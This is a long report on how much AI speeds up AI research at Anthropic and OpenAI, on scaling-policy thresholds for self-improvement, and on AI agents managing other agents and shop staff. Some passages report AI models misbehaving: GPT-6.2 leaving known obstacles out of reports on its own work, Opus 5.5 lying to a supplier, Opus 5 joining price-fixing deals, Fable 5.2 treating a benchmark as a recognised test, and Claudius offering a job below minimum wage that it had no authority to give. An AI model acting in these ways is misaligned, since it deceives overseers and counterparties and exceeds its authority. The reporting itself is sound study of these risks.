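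However, the share of work wrongly marked as level 4 may have grown. Raters are more likely to mistake level 3 work for level 4 than to mistake level 2 work for it, and by August most of the work was at level 3. But a large part of the increase is probably real, because error could explain all of it only if that share had risen from under 1% to 26% in six months.

The records could also mislead a rater. A Slack thread may show what someone asked Claude to do and what Claude produced, but not the idea a researcher had on the way to work, so Claude could get credit for that idea. AI judges can also be too generous, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects, although the Claude judge in Anthropic's test of next steps did not always favor Claude.

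Any such percentage also depends on how much each kind of task counts. If all 378 kinds counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. If those 98 were mostly small jobs, Claude would be leading much less than 26% of Anthropic's working hours. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers the measurements a prototype, and that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent checks. The company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them much the same access as its own risk assessors.

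Other measures would depend less on a rater's judgment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to labour. Both should change if agents took over work from staff. But spending records can't show who led a particular task, and the capital share would also rise if processors became more expensive.

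### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's six categories of work to sort the text, measured in tokens, that its researchers' coding agents produced, rather than to rate who leads each task. In January, most of that text went into code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

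This fits the human-direction view, but token counts understate planning. A decision to drop one experiment and give its processors to another takes one sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines, so an agent could influence many decisions and still produce very little planning text. OpenAI provides better evidence in its statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

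OpenAI also had an agent classify whether researchers' requests had succeeded, leaving out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. Many of these assisted successes could count as level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which allows for correction, but none would count as level 5. A laboratory that published only the share of work its agents lead would hide this difference.

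Agent labour has grown very quickly. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. These figures show how much the staff rely on agents, but they don't measure the quality of the work, because an hour counts the same whether or not the idea was good.

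Another sign of change, which requires no grader, is that researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support. The company knows of no other human-staffed channel that has received those questions instead. Attendance has also fallen at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. The researchers seem to be taking these questions to agents, which colleagues describe as excellent at fixing problems with internal systems. People can check troubleshooting advice immediately by seeing whether the experiment then runs.

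### Why code grew faster than research

Anthropic's figures for code are much higher than its 26%. In mid-2026 The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and in a securities filing that autumn Anthropic put the share at over 90% for September. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before. According to the filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a staff survey, the median respondent reported about four times the output.

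Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet, in its view, doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

All of these figures can be true, because writing code is only part of research. Let *w* be the share of working time that coding took before AI, and *k* the number of times faster it has become. If nothing else speeds up, then:

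overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *w*) + *w*/*k*)

Suppose coding took half of an engineer's time. Making it eight times faster would speed up the whole job by 1.78 times, and making it 45 times faster would speed it up by 1.96 times. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the job would take just as long. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports a textbook case at Anthropic, which had to wait for people to review code as Claude wrote more of it.

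The share of code that Claude writes is an even weaker measure of speed. An engineer might spend as long specifying and checking a program as they once spent typing it, so Claude could write 90% of the code without saving any time.

Some of the additional code is also probably worth less. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, considers a case where other work strictly limits how much code engineers can use. If that work took half their time and did not speed up, they could at most double their code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write code they would not have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's analysis gave an example of the second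 case, in which a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

Surveys can also be weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample, its framing and its coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. In October, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence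 because people had put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

Even if the median of four times were accurate, Anthropic's progress might not have doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. AI systems improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. This assumes that better methods previously accounted for between half and two-thirds of progress.

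Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so if computing power stays the same, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Staff who did four times as much work would find better methods twice as fast. If methods account for half to two-thirds of progress, overall progress would be about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, which agrees with the August Risk Report.

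Cotra uses the same model to estimate how much help researchers would need for progress to double. Rounding the required speed-up in methods to between 2 and 3 times and squaring it gives 4 to 9 times the labour. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times, but this figure is very uncertain. It is close to the 12 in the October polls, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

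### Thresholds for AI that does research

Both companies have safety rules that depend on how much AI contributes to research. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one, perhaps faster than people can check them.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when two conditions hold. First, its models' abilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing research, rather than from other causes such as faster growth in computing power.

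In August the company judged that it had not reached this threshold, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company had fewer good ways to tell because its models had become too capable for its best tests of research tasks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since superseded that judgment. For 11 weeks METR examined internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmarks gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR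 was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

Other recent estimates were lower. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models. Much of the increase between the estimates may therefore reflect better data rather than a sudden change at the company.

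Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is a matter of interpretation. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that it has. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The August claim that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI could still have been true in October. If AI caused 80% of the rise in the rate of progress from 1 to 1.9, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18, and AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. But the policy compares current progress with past progress, and that ratio is close to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also read the public and private versions of the Risk Report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was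 occurring".

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and promises the company's own analysis, including where it stands in relation to its policy. According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that the benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also acknowledges that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

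METR's findings also show that AI can greatly speed up research without leading most of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by helping people rather than by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish takes the assessment to mean that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

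OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) includes AI self-improvement among the abilities it tracks. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a whole model generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A doubling of speed is enough to cross Anthropic's threshold but is well short of this fivefold increase.

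In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set this target in 2025, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Research intern" is not one of the framework's levels, though it sounds closer to "High" than to "Critical". OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" at its release, but for its cybersecurity ability. The company says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to systems that improve themselves.

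### Who found the enzyme

It is difficult to measure who led the work even for a single well-known result. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Together the agents ran for nearly 20,000 hours, as many hours as one person works full-time in about ten years. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

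Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude while using it. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October 2026). Anthropic had already said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, September 2026).

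If Anthropic is right about the transcripts, the Copenhagen team's work did not reach the agents by either of those routes. Two groups searching similar databases could well find the same thing independently, as often happens in science. But this reply does not address the explanation Mestre thought more likely, which is that biologists who knew the field could have told the agents which gene families to examine, or picked the one interesting candidate from a long list. On Epoch AI's scale, the same 21 hours of searching would count as level 4 if the agents had started from a broad request and ranked the candidates themselves, and as level 3 or lower if people had made those choices. The number of agents and the hours they ran would be the same either way, so only a record of what people told the agents before and during the search could show which happened.

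## How well an agent plans, assigns and checks the work of others

An agent can try to manage other agents by dividing up their work and judging the results. When 950 agents searched DNA databases for an enzyme, for example, somebody had to divide up the search beforehand and pick the result worth announcing afterwards. Researchers have tried using agents as managers in simulated offices, on software bugs and in a real shop, mostly with models that stronger ones have since replaced.

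### One small project, step by step

Management is easier to test when it is split into steps: dividing a goal into tasks, assigning them, monitoring progress, replanning and reporting. Suppose a shop's owner wants a gift box on sale on the website within eight days. An agent in charge might plan the work like this:

| Task | Worker | Days | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Choose the contents | Buying agent | 1 | – |
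| B. Order the goods and take delivery | Buying agent | 4 | A |
| C. Photograph a finished box | Sales assistant | 1 | B |
| D. Write the web page | Writing agent | 1 | A |
| E. Publish the page | Website agent | 1 | C and D |

Engineers call such a plan a task graph. The longest chain, A–B–C–E, takes seven days, which leaves one day to spare. The page's text could be four days late without delaying anything. A manager therefore gains nothing by hurrying the writing agent, but may miss the deadline if it forgets to chase the supplier.

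On day 3 the supplier warns that the goods will be three days late, so without changes the plan will end on day 10. An agent that drew up a perfect graph could still fail here by not reading the supplier's message. A manager that is monitoring the project will see that the delay affects the photograph and therefore the launch, and can replan. The photograph needs only one box, so the manager pays a courier to bring samples by day 5, and the page goes up on day 7 with a note that boxes ship from day 9. The manager then has to report the courier's fee and the shipping date to the owner, who may prefer to wait.

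### GPT-5 in charge of a simulated office

Masters and colleagues built a mathematical model of this job and a test based on it. They treat a project as a partially observable stochastic game. It is a game because several participants act, each with their own aims. It is stochastic because chance affects what happens, and partially observable because nobody sees everything. The model has seven parts:

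- *I*, the participants: the manager and every worker, human or AI.
- *S*, the possible states of the project. A state records the task graph, the workers and their skills, all messages, the work finished so far, and how much the client cares about cost, speed and quality.
- *b*⁰, the probability of each starting state.
- *A*ᵢ, the actions open to participant *i*. The manager can assign a task, for example, and a worker can ask for more information about one.
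- *O*ᵢ, what participant *i* can see. The manager sees the graph and the messages, but perhaps not the client's real priorities.
- *P*, the probability of each next state, and of what everyone then sees, given the current state and everyone's actions. The same task might take a worker two hours or six.
- *R*ᵢ, what participant *i* gains or loses. The manager loses a lot for breaking a hard constraint, such as a legal requirement, and less for breaking a soft one.

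If all the participants have the same *R*, they only have to cooperate. If they don't, a sales assistant might rush the photograph to get on with other work, and the manager's best plan depends on how the staff will respond to it. The ideal outcome in the model is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. It must also be impossible to improve the outcome for one participant without making it worse for another.

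The test does not require a manager to find this ideal. It has 20 projects, such as launching an airline route, applying for a banking licence and restructuring a multinational's workforce. The workers are AI agents and simulated human specialists, so no real person worked for the AI manager. Specialists join and leave partway through, and a simulated client may want speed, then quality, then compliance with the rules.

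Masters and colleagues measured five things. Goal achievement is the share of points earned on 10 to 25 deliverables, with the critical ones worth most. Constraint adherence falls with each soft constraint the manager breaks and drops to zero if the manager breaks a hard one. The other three measures are fit with the client's priorities, communication with the client, and the simulated hours the project took.

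GPT-5 managed every project five times in each of three ways. In the first, the program picked the type of action at random and GPT-5 filled in the details. In the second, GPT-5 reasoned about each action before taking it. In the third, GPT-5 assigned every task at the start and then left the team alone.

| How GPT-5 managed | Goal achievement (0 to 1) | Constraint adherence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
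| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| One reasoned action at a time | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

GPT-5 achieved more of the goal when it stopped managing after the first step than when it continued. Continued management helped it keep to the constraints, but projects took 46.9 simulated hours on average, because later tasks had to wait while simulated people finished earlier ones. Assigning everything at once was much faster in 16 of the 20 projects, and saved 83 hours on a marketing campaign. No approach did well on all three of goals, constraints and time.

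The step-by-step manager also completed 80% of the tasks in its plans but earned only 31% of the points for the goal. Either its plans left out things the client needed or the finished work was not good enough. The gift-box project could fail in the same way: the team could finish all five tasks and still have a web page that can't take payments.

GPT-5 was better than an older model, GPT-4.1, at dividing up work, but there is little sign that it was better at following up on it. Over 100 runs each, GPT-5 split up tasks 217 times and added 234 dependencies, while GPT-4.1 split up tasks 15 times and added 9 dependencies. But GPT-5 sent fewer than half as many messages and asked for the project's status 15 times, compared with 126 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 achieved more of the goals, but the two models scored about the same on constraints, priorities and communication. In a sample record from a bank's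 capital report, 24 of GPT-5's first 30 actions assigned tasks and none inspected finished work.

The study had no human manager for comparison, so it is hard to know how bad a score of 0.502 is. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models. The results are therefore better evidence about which parts of management are hard than about how well current agents manage.

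### A strong model directing a weak one

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, tested whether a good manager can make up for a weak worker. The task was to fix 200 real bugs in open-source Python projects, and a fix counted if it passed the project's own tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model.

The manager could not open any files. It started from the bug report and gave workers up to three questions to answer, such as where a function is and how it handles default values. After at most three rounds, it wrote a plan. A worker then changed the code, and the manager approved the change or returned it with corrections, for at most three rounds.

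Liu compared this with four other arrangements. Liu tested one of them, a weak model managing another copy of itself, on only 50 of the bugs.

| Arrangement | All 200 bugs | Subset of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 62% | 64% |
| Strong model alone | 60% | – |
| Weak worker, strong model only reviews | 53% | – |
| Weak model alone | 51% | 44% |
| Weak manager, weak worker | – | 42% |

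With a strong manager, the weak model fixed 23 more bugs than it did alone, about as many as the strong model fixed alone. Liu estimates that the strong model needed 6,600 tokens per bug as a manager, compared with 30,000 when it did all the work itself. Reviewing finished work added only two points, so most of the benefit came from investigating and planning before the worker started.

A weak model managing another weak model fixed one fewer bug out of 50 than the weak model did alone. Liu concludes from this that the manager has to be more capable than the worker, but also notes that identical set-ups can differ by 10 points on small samples. The weak manager gave no visible benefit, even though the pair used about five times as many tokens as the weak model alone. This makes it less likely that the strong manager's team did well only because its worker had more attempts. The weak manager's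 plans often named files that did not exist or missed the cause of the bug, and the worker carried them out anyway.

In an earlier version, the manager could read the files itself and did worse. It tended to open a file, compare it with what it had learned in training, and declare that the fix was already there. Teams with such a manager fixed none or one of five trial bugs. When Liu took away file access, they fixed two, and when the manager could also ask follow-up questions, they fixed three. Liu argues that developers train models to do whole jobs alone, so a manager that can read files draws its own conclusions when it should send someone to investigate.

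Five bugs are too few to establish this. The projects had also publicly fixed these bugs long before, so the model may have seen the repaired code in training. That mistake would be less likely with a shop's private records, though an agent could still assume that a routine task was done because it usually is.

Ordinary code did part of the managing in Liu's experiment. An early manager produced 317 questions about one bug and crashed the system, so Liu's program now limits the number of questions. The program also ends the investigation if the manager keeps asking, and changes how much freedom the worker has. Teams fixed 32 of 50 bugs when the worker could use its own judgement on the first attempt and had to follow corrections exactly after that. They fixed 27 when the worker had freedom throughout, and 26 when it had none.

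### Larger teams and the problem of combining their work

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) left more of these decisions to the manager, which chooses how many workers to create, what role each has, and which of several cheap models each runs on. The workers can run at the same time, and the manager is not allowed to do any of the work itself. Ten models managed teams on 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading sets of files, tracing a computer failure through its logs, filling in a table from web searches, and writing a survey of research papers.

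GPT-5.4 was the best manager, averaging 50.5 out of 100. The best worker model scored 24.4 working alone. Gao and colleagues did not report GPT-5.4's score without a team, so the gain could come from the team or from using a stronger model.

Claude Haiku 4.5 offers a fairer comparison because it was tested both as a manager and alone. It averaged 33.1 with a team and 23.8 alone, although none of the workers it could choose was much stronger than Haiku. This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that a weak manager is no help, but the scores on individual tasks suggest an explanation. On questions about sets of more than 24 documents, which several workers can read at once, Haiku rose from 16 alone to 40 with a team. On downloading files, it dropped from 40 to 34. A team can help even under a weak manager if the job is too big for one agent and divides cleanly, but the work of fixing a single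 software bug often can't be divided that way.

An AI grader scored managers on dividing the work, delegating it and combining the results, and gave combining the lowest marks overall. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer, since extra workers help little if they repeat one another's work or wait for the same result.

A manager that combines results also depends on honest reports. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Small omission rates add up in a large team. If each of *n* workers independently has a chance *q* of hiding a serious problem, the chance that at least one does is:

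1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each agent independently has a 2% chance of giving an inaccurate summary of its work, the chance of at least one inaccurate summary is about 6% for a team of three and 64% for a team of 50. A manager of 50 agents therefore can't rely on their summaries and has to inspect some of the work.

### An AI chief executive for an AI shopkeeper

Inspection helps only if the manager notices mistakes that the worker missed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a manager that often didn't. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. At first it lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5) and better tools, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items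 in a week, and Claudius had to report to it.

After Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and gave away half as many items. Cash was more lenient than it would seem from those figures. It turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the requests it decided. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which give up all the revenue from a sale rather than part of it, as a discount does.

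The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic had changed several things at once and thinks this may have happened in spite of Cash. One reason it gives is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent objected, and another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". Suppose a shopkeeper makes a bad decision 10% of the time. A manager that misses a fifth of these lets through bad decisions 2% of the time, but one with the same blind spots as the shopkeeper might miss four-fifths, which would raise the figure to 8%.

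Written procedures helped more than the chief executive did. Anthropic told Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic delivery estimates. It also added an agent called Clothius to make T-shirts and other branded goods, so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two roles were clearly separate.

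People still stocked the shelves, made the deliveries and stepped in when customers tricked the agents. The arrangement also did badly outside Anthropic, at the Wall Street Journal. A shopkeeper agent and a chief executive agent there started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, with ruinous results, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

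### A simulated year in business

These shops ran on models from 2025. Researchers can compare newer models under the same rules in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, restock the machine and pay $2 a day for the site. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over several runs. Because the agent has no staff, the test measures monitoring and replanning over thousands of messages, but not delegation.

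Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average in February 2026, at just over $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, around four times Astra's result, though this is a calculation rather than a person's actual score. Record scores have risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, they would reach the estimate nearly five years after September, but a new way of bargaining or choosing products could raise them suddenly.

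A model's general ability is a poor guide to its Vending-Bench score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives GPT-6 Sol an average of $14,428 and Claude Fable 5.1 only $5,422, although Fable 5.1 was one of the two best models on Epoch AI's office tasks. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing the benchmark. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its rank may therefore be a poor measure of how it would run a real machine, where it would have less reason to suspect a test.

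The test also shows that agents may lie or collude when their instructions mention only profit. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid its old supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the old one had charged these lower prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games against rival machines. Opus 5.5 considered such agreements about thirty times and rejected them all. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, and Andon Labs never saw it lie, so a high score does not require dishonesty.

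AI agents have had more trouble winning real customers than simulated ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent and run real businesses. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display were losing money, from $18 to $503 each, and they had made 12 sales in total. Many new businesses lose money at first, so these figures may improve. The agents also had to find something people wanted to buy, whereas Vending-Bench supplies a steady stream of simulated customers who want snacks.

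### What carries over to human teams

The parts of management that concern the work itself should carry over from programs to people. The gift box has to be photographed before it goes on sale, whether by a person or a program. An agent that misses a late delivery when managing programs will presumably miss it when managing people. The habits that helped the agents, such as checking a price before quoting it or letting a worker try their own approach before giving exact orders, are also familiar from human workplaces.

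Success with agents is weaker evidence that a system can direct people, because people differ from agents in ways that make them harder to manage. In the bank project, GPT-5 gave six tasks to the same credit specialist within its first 25 actions. If the specialist is a program, the manager may be able to run six copies of it, but a person has to do the tasks one after another and will do the last one worse because they are tired after a long day.

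People also remember how a manager has treated them. A shop assistant, for example, may resent it when a newer colleague gets the Saturday shifts. Liu's worker could have its code sent back twice with orders to follow the corrections exactly, and would start on the next bug without resenting it.

Human staff bargain over their pay, hours and duties, while the agents in these tests did not bargain for themselves. Vending-Bench includes negotiation, but with simulated suppliers that an agent can deceive and then replace. Employees who catch their manager inventing figures will talk to one another, and the manager will still need them the next day. When somebody reported thefts from the office shop, Claudius offered that person a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

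AI and human workers can both know things their manager doesn't, but what a human knows can be harder for the manager to find out. One of Liu's AI workers fixed a bug by adding a setting that the manager's plan had left out, because the worker had seen the code and the manager had only read reports about it. A manager can usually search an agent's full record for whatever it left out of its report. A shop assistant's knowledge of which customers pay late may not be written down anywhere, and the assistant can choose whether to share it. GPT-5's habit of assigning work and rarely asking about it would therefore do much more harm in a human team.

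An agent's mistakes might do less damage in a shop with experienced employees, like those Andon Labs has hired, than in a team made up entirely of agents. Human staff can refuse a foolish instruction or quietly correct it, whereas Liu's weak workers carried out plans that made no sense, and Claudius and Cash agreed with each other about the onions until a person stepped in. The staff's corrections would also make the agent look like a better manager than it was, unless someone recorded how often they were needed.

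## What happened when AI agents managed shop and café staff

Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of human staff at two businesses, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Both businesses have lost money, and both agents have been very lenient with their staff. In the summer of 2026, the San Francisco agent recommended dismissing an employee, and the lab did so. In a blog post quoted in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they don't want a chain of such shops. They believe AI-run businesses are coming anyway, and would rather run the first ones themselves while monitoring every interaction.

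Most of the available information about the two businesses comes from the lab, which benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as a marketing tool. The lab has published many embarrassing details, which makes its account more believable, but an AI boss's mistakes also attract more publicity than uneventful operation would.

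### Opening the shop

Andon Market opened in Cow Hollow, San Francisco, on 1 April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and branded goods.

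Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off, and turned down computer science and physics students because they lacked retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports two full-time hires, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* quotes a part-time employee who was one of three.

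Luna also hired tradespeople. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes how Luna looked for contractors and painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. One painter it picked was in Afghanistan, apparently because Luna got stuck near the top of an alphabetical menu of locations. Apart from that mistake, dealing with tradespeople was the part of managing people that went best. A painter already knows the trade and does one job that anyone can inspect, while a shop assistant's work is ongoing and the manager has to keep following it up.

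Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, responds to readers who suspected a stunt and wanted to see which decisions people had made. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertain strategy. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) and the reports above mention the following human contributions to opening the shop and running it day to day.

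| Part of the work | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned the interior, found and paid contractors | Signed the lease and helped with permits |
| Employment | Advertised, interviewed and chose staff | Employ the staff formally, guarantee their pay, and sort out pay when Luna cancels a shift |
| Weekend shifts | Scheduled too few staff | Discussed the problem with Luna, which then changed the schedule |
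| Sales | Takes orders by phone | Look after the shop floor |
| Oversight | Refers some decisions to the Board | Receive alerts from a program that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions, and can step in over Slack |

Some of these contributions matter more than others for judging Luna as a manager. The lab's help with signing a lease hardly matters, because that takes little management skill. But noticing that a busy weekend has too few staff is a large part of a shop manager's job, and the lab may have done that for Luna. A list of the kinds of help also doesn't show how often people gave it. Luna would deserve most of the credit and blame if there were only two conversations about staffing in five months, but not if there were two a week.

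### Stock, shifts and losses

SFist reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, and The Next Web reports that it lost the staff rota the day after. Luna contacted its employees at the last minute, and one agreed to come in.

Luna also placed strange orders. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need on sale. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* also reports misprinted mugs, $700 worth of prints of Luna's own art, many candles, and repeat orders of products that had not sold. The repeat orders are the most worrying, because they suggest that Luna was not using its sales records to correct bad orders.

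Soon after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports. The founders were right. By the time of the Bloomberg report the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* says that the bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. (The Hustle has the shop "down $62k", which probably confuses what was left with what had gone.)

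The balance of Luna's account fell by $38,814, and five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the rent came out of that account, sales must have covered nearly all the other costs paid from it, including stock and any wages. That is hard to believe, because a visitor in September found no customers and nothing useful in the shop, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs probably paid some of the bills separately, in which case the true loss is larger than the fall in the balance.

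Luna's break-even figure of $500 a day may also be too low. If it refers to sales, and goods cost half their selling price, the shop would have $250 a day left after paying its suppliers. That would cover the rent, which is about $250 a day, but leave nothing for wages.

Luna handled sales as well as managing the staff, and this created another problem. Customers buy things by talking to the agent on a wired telephone. When John Torous and Jill Noorily, of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, visited in June, Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not sell them anything, because nobody had authorised the staff to accept payment. According to The Next Web, the visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which payment links failed and some messages went unanswered. They eventually got two mugs, both broken. A manager who expected to be away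 now and then would have authorised someone else to take payment, which Luna could have done in one message.

### An easy boss

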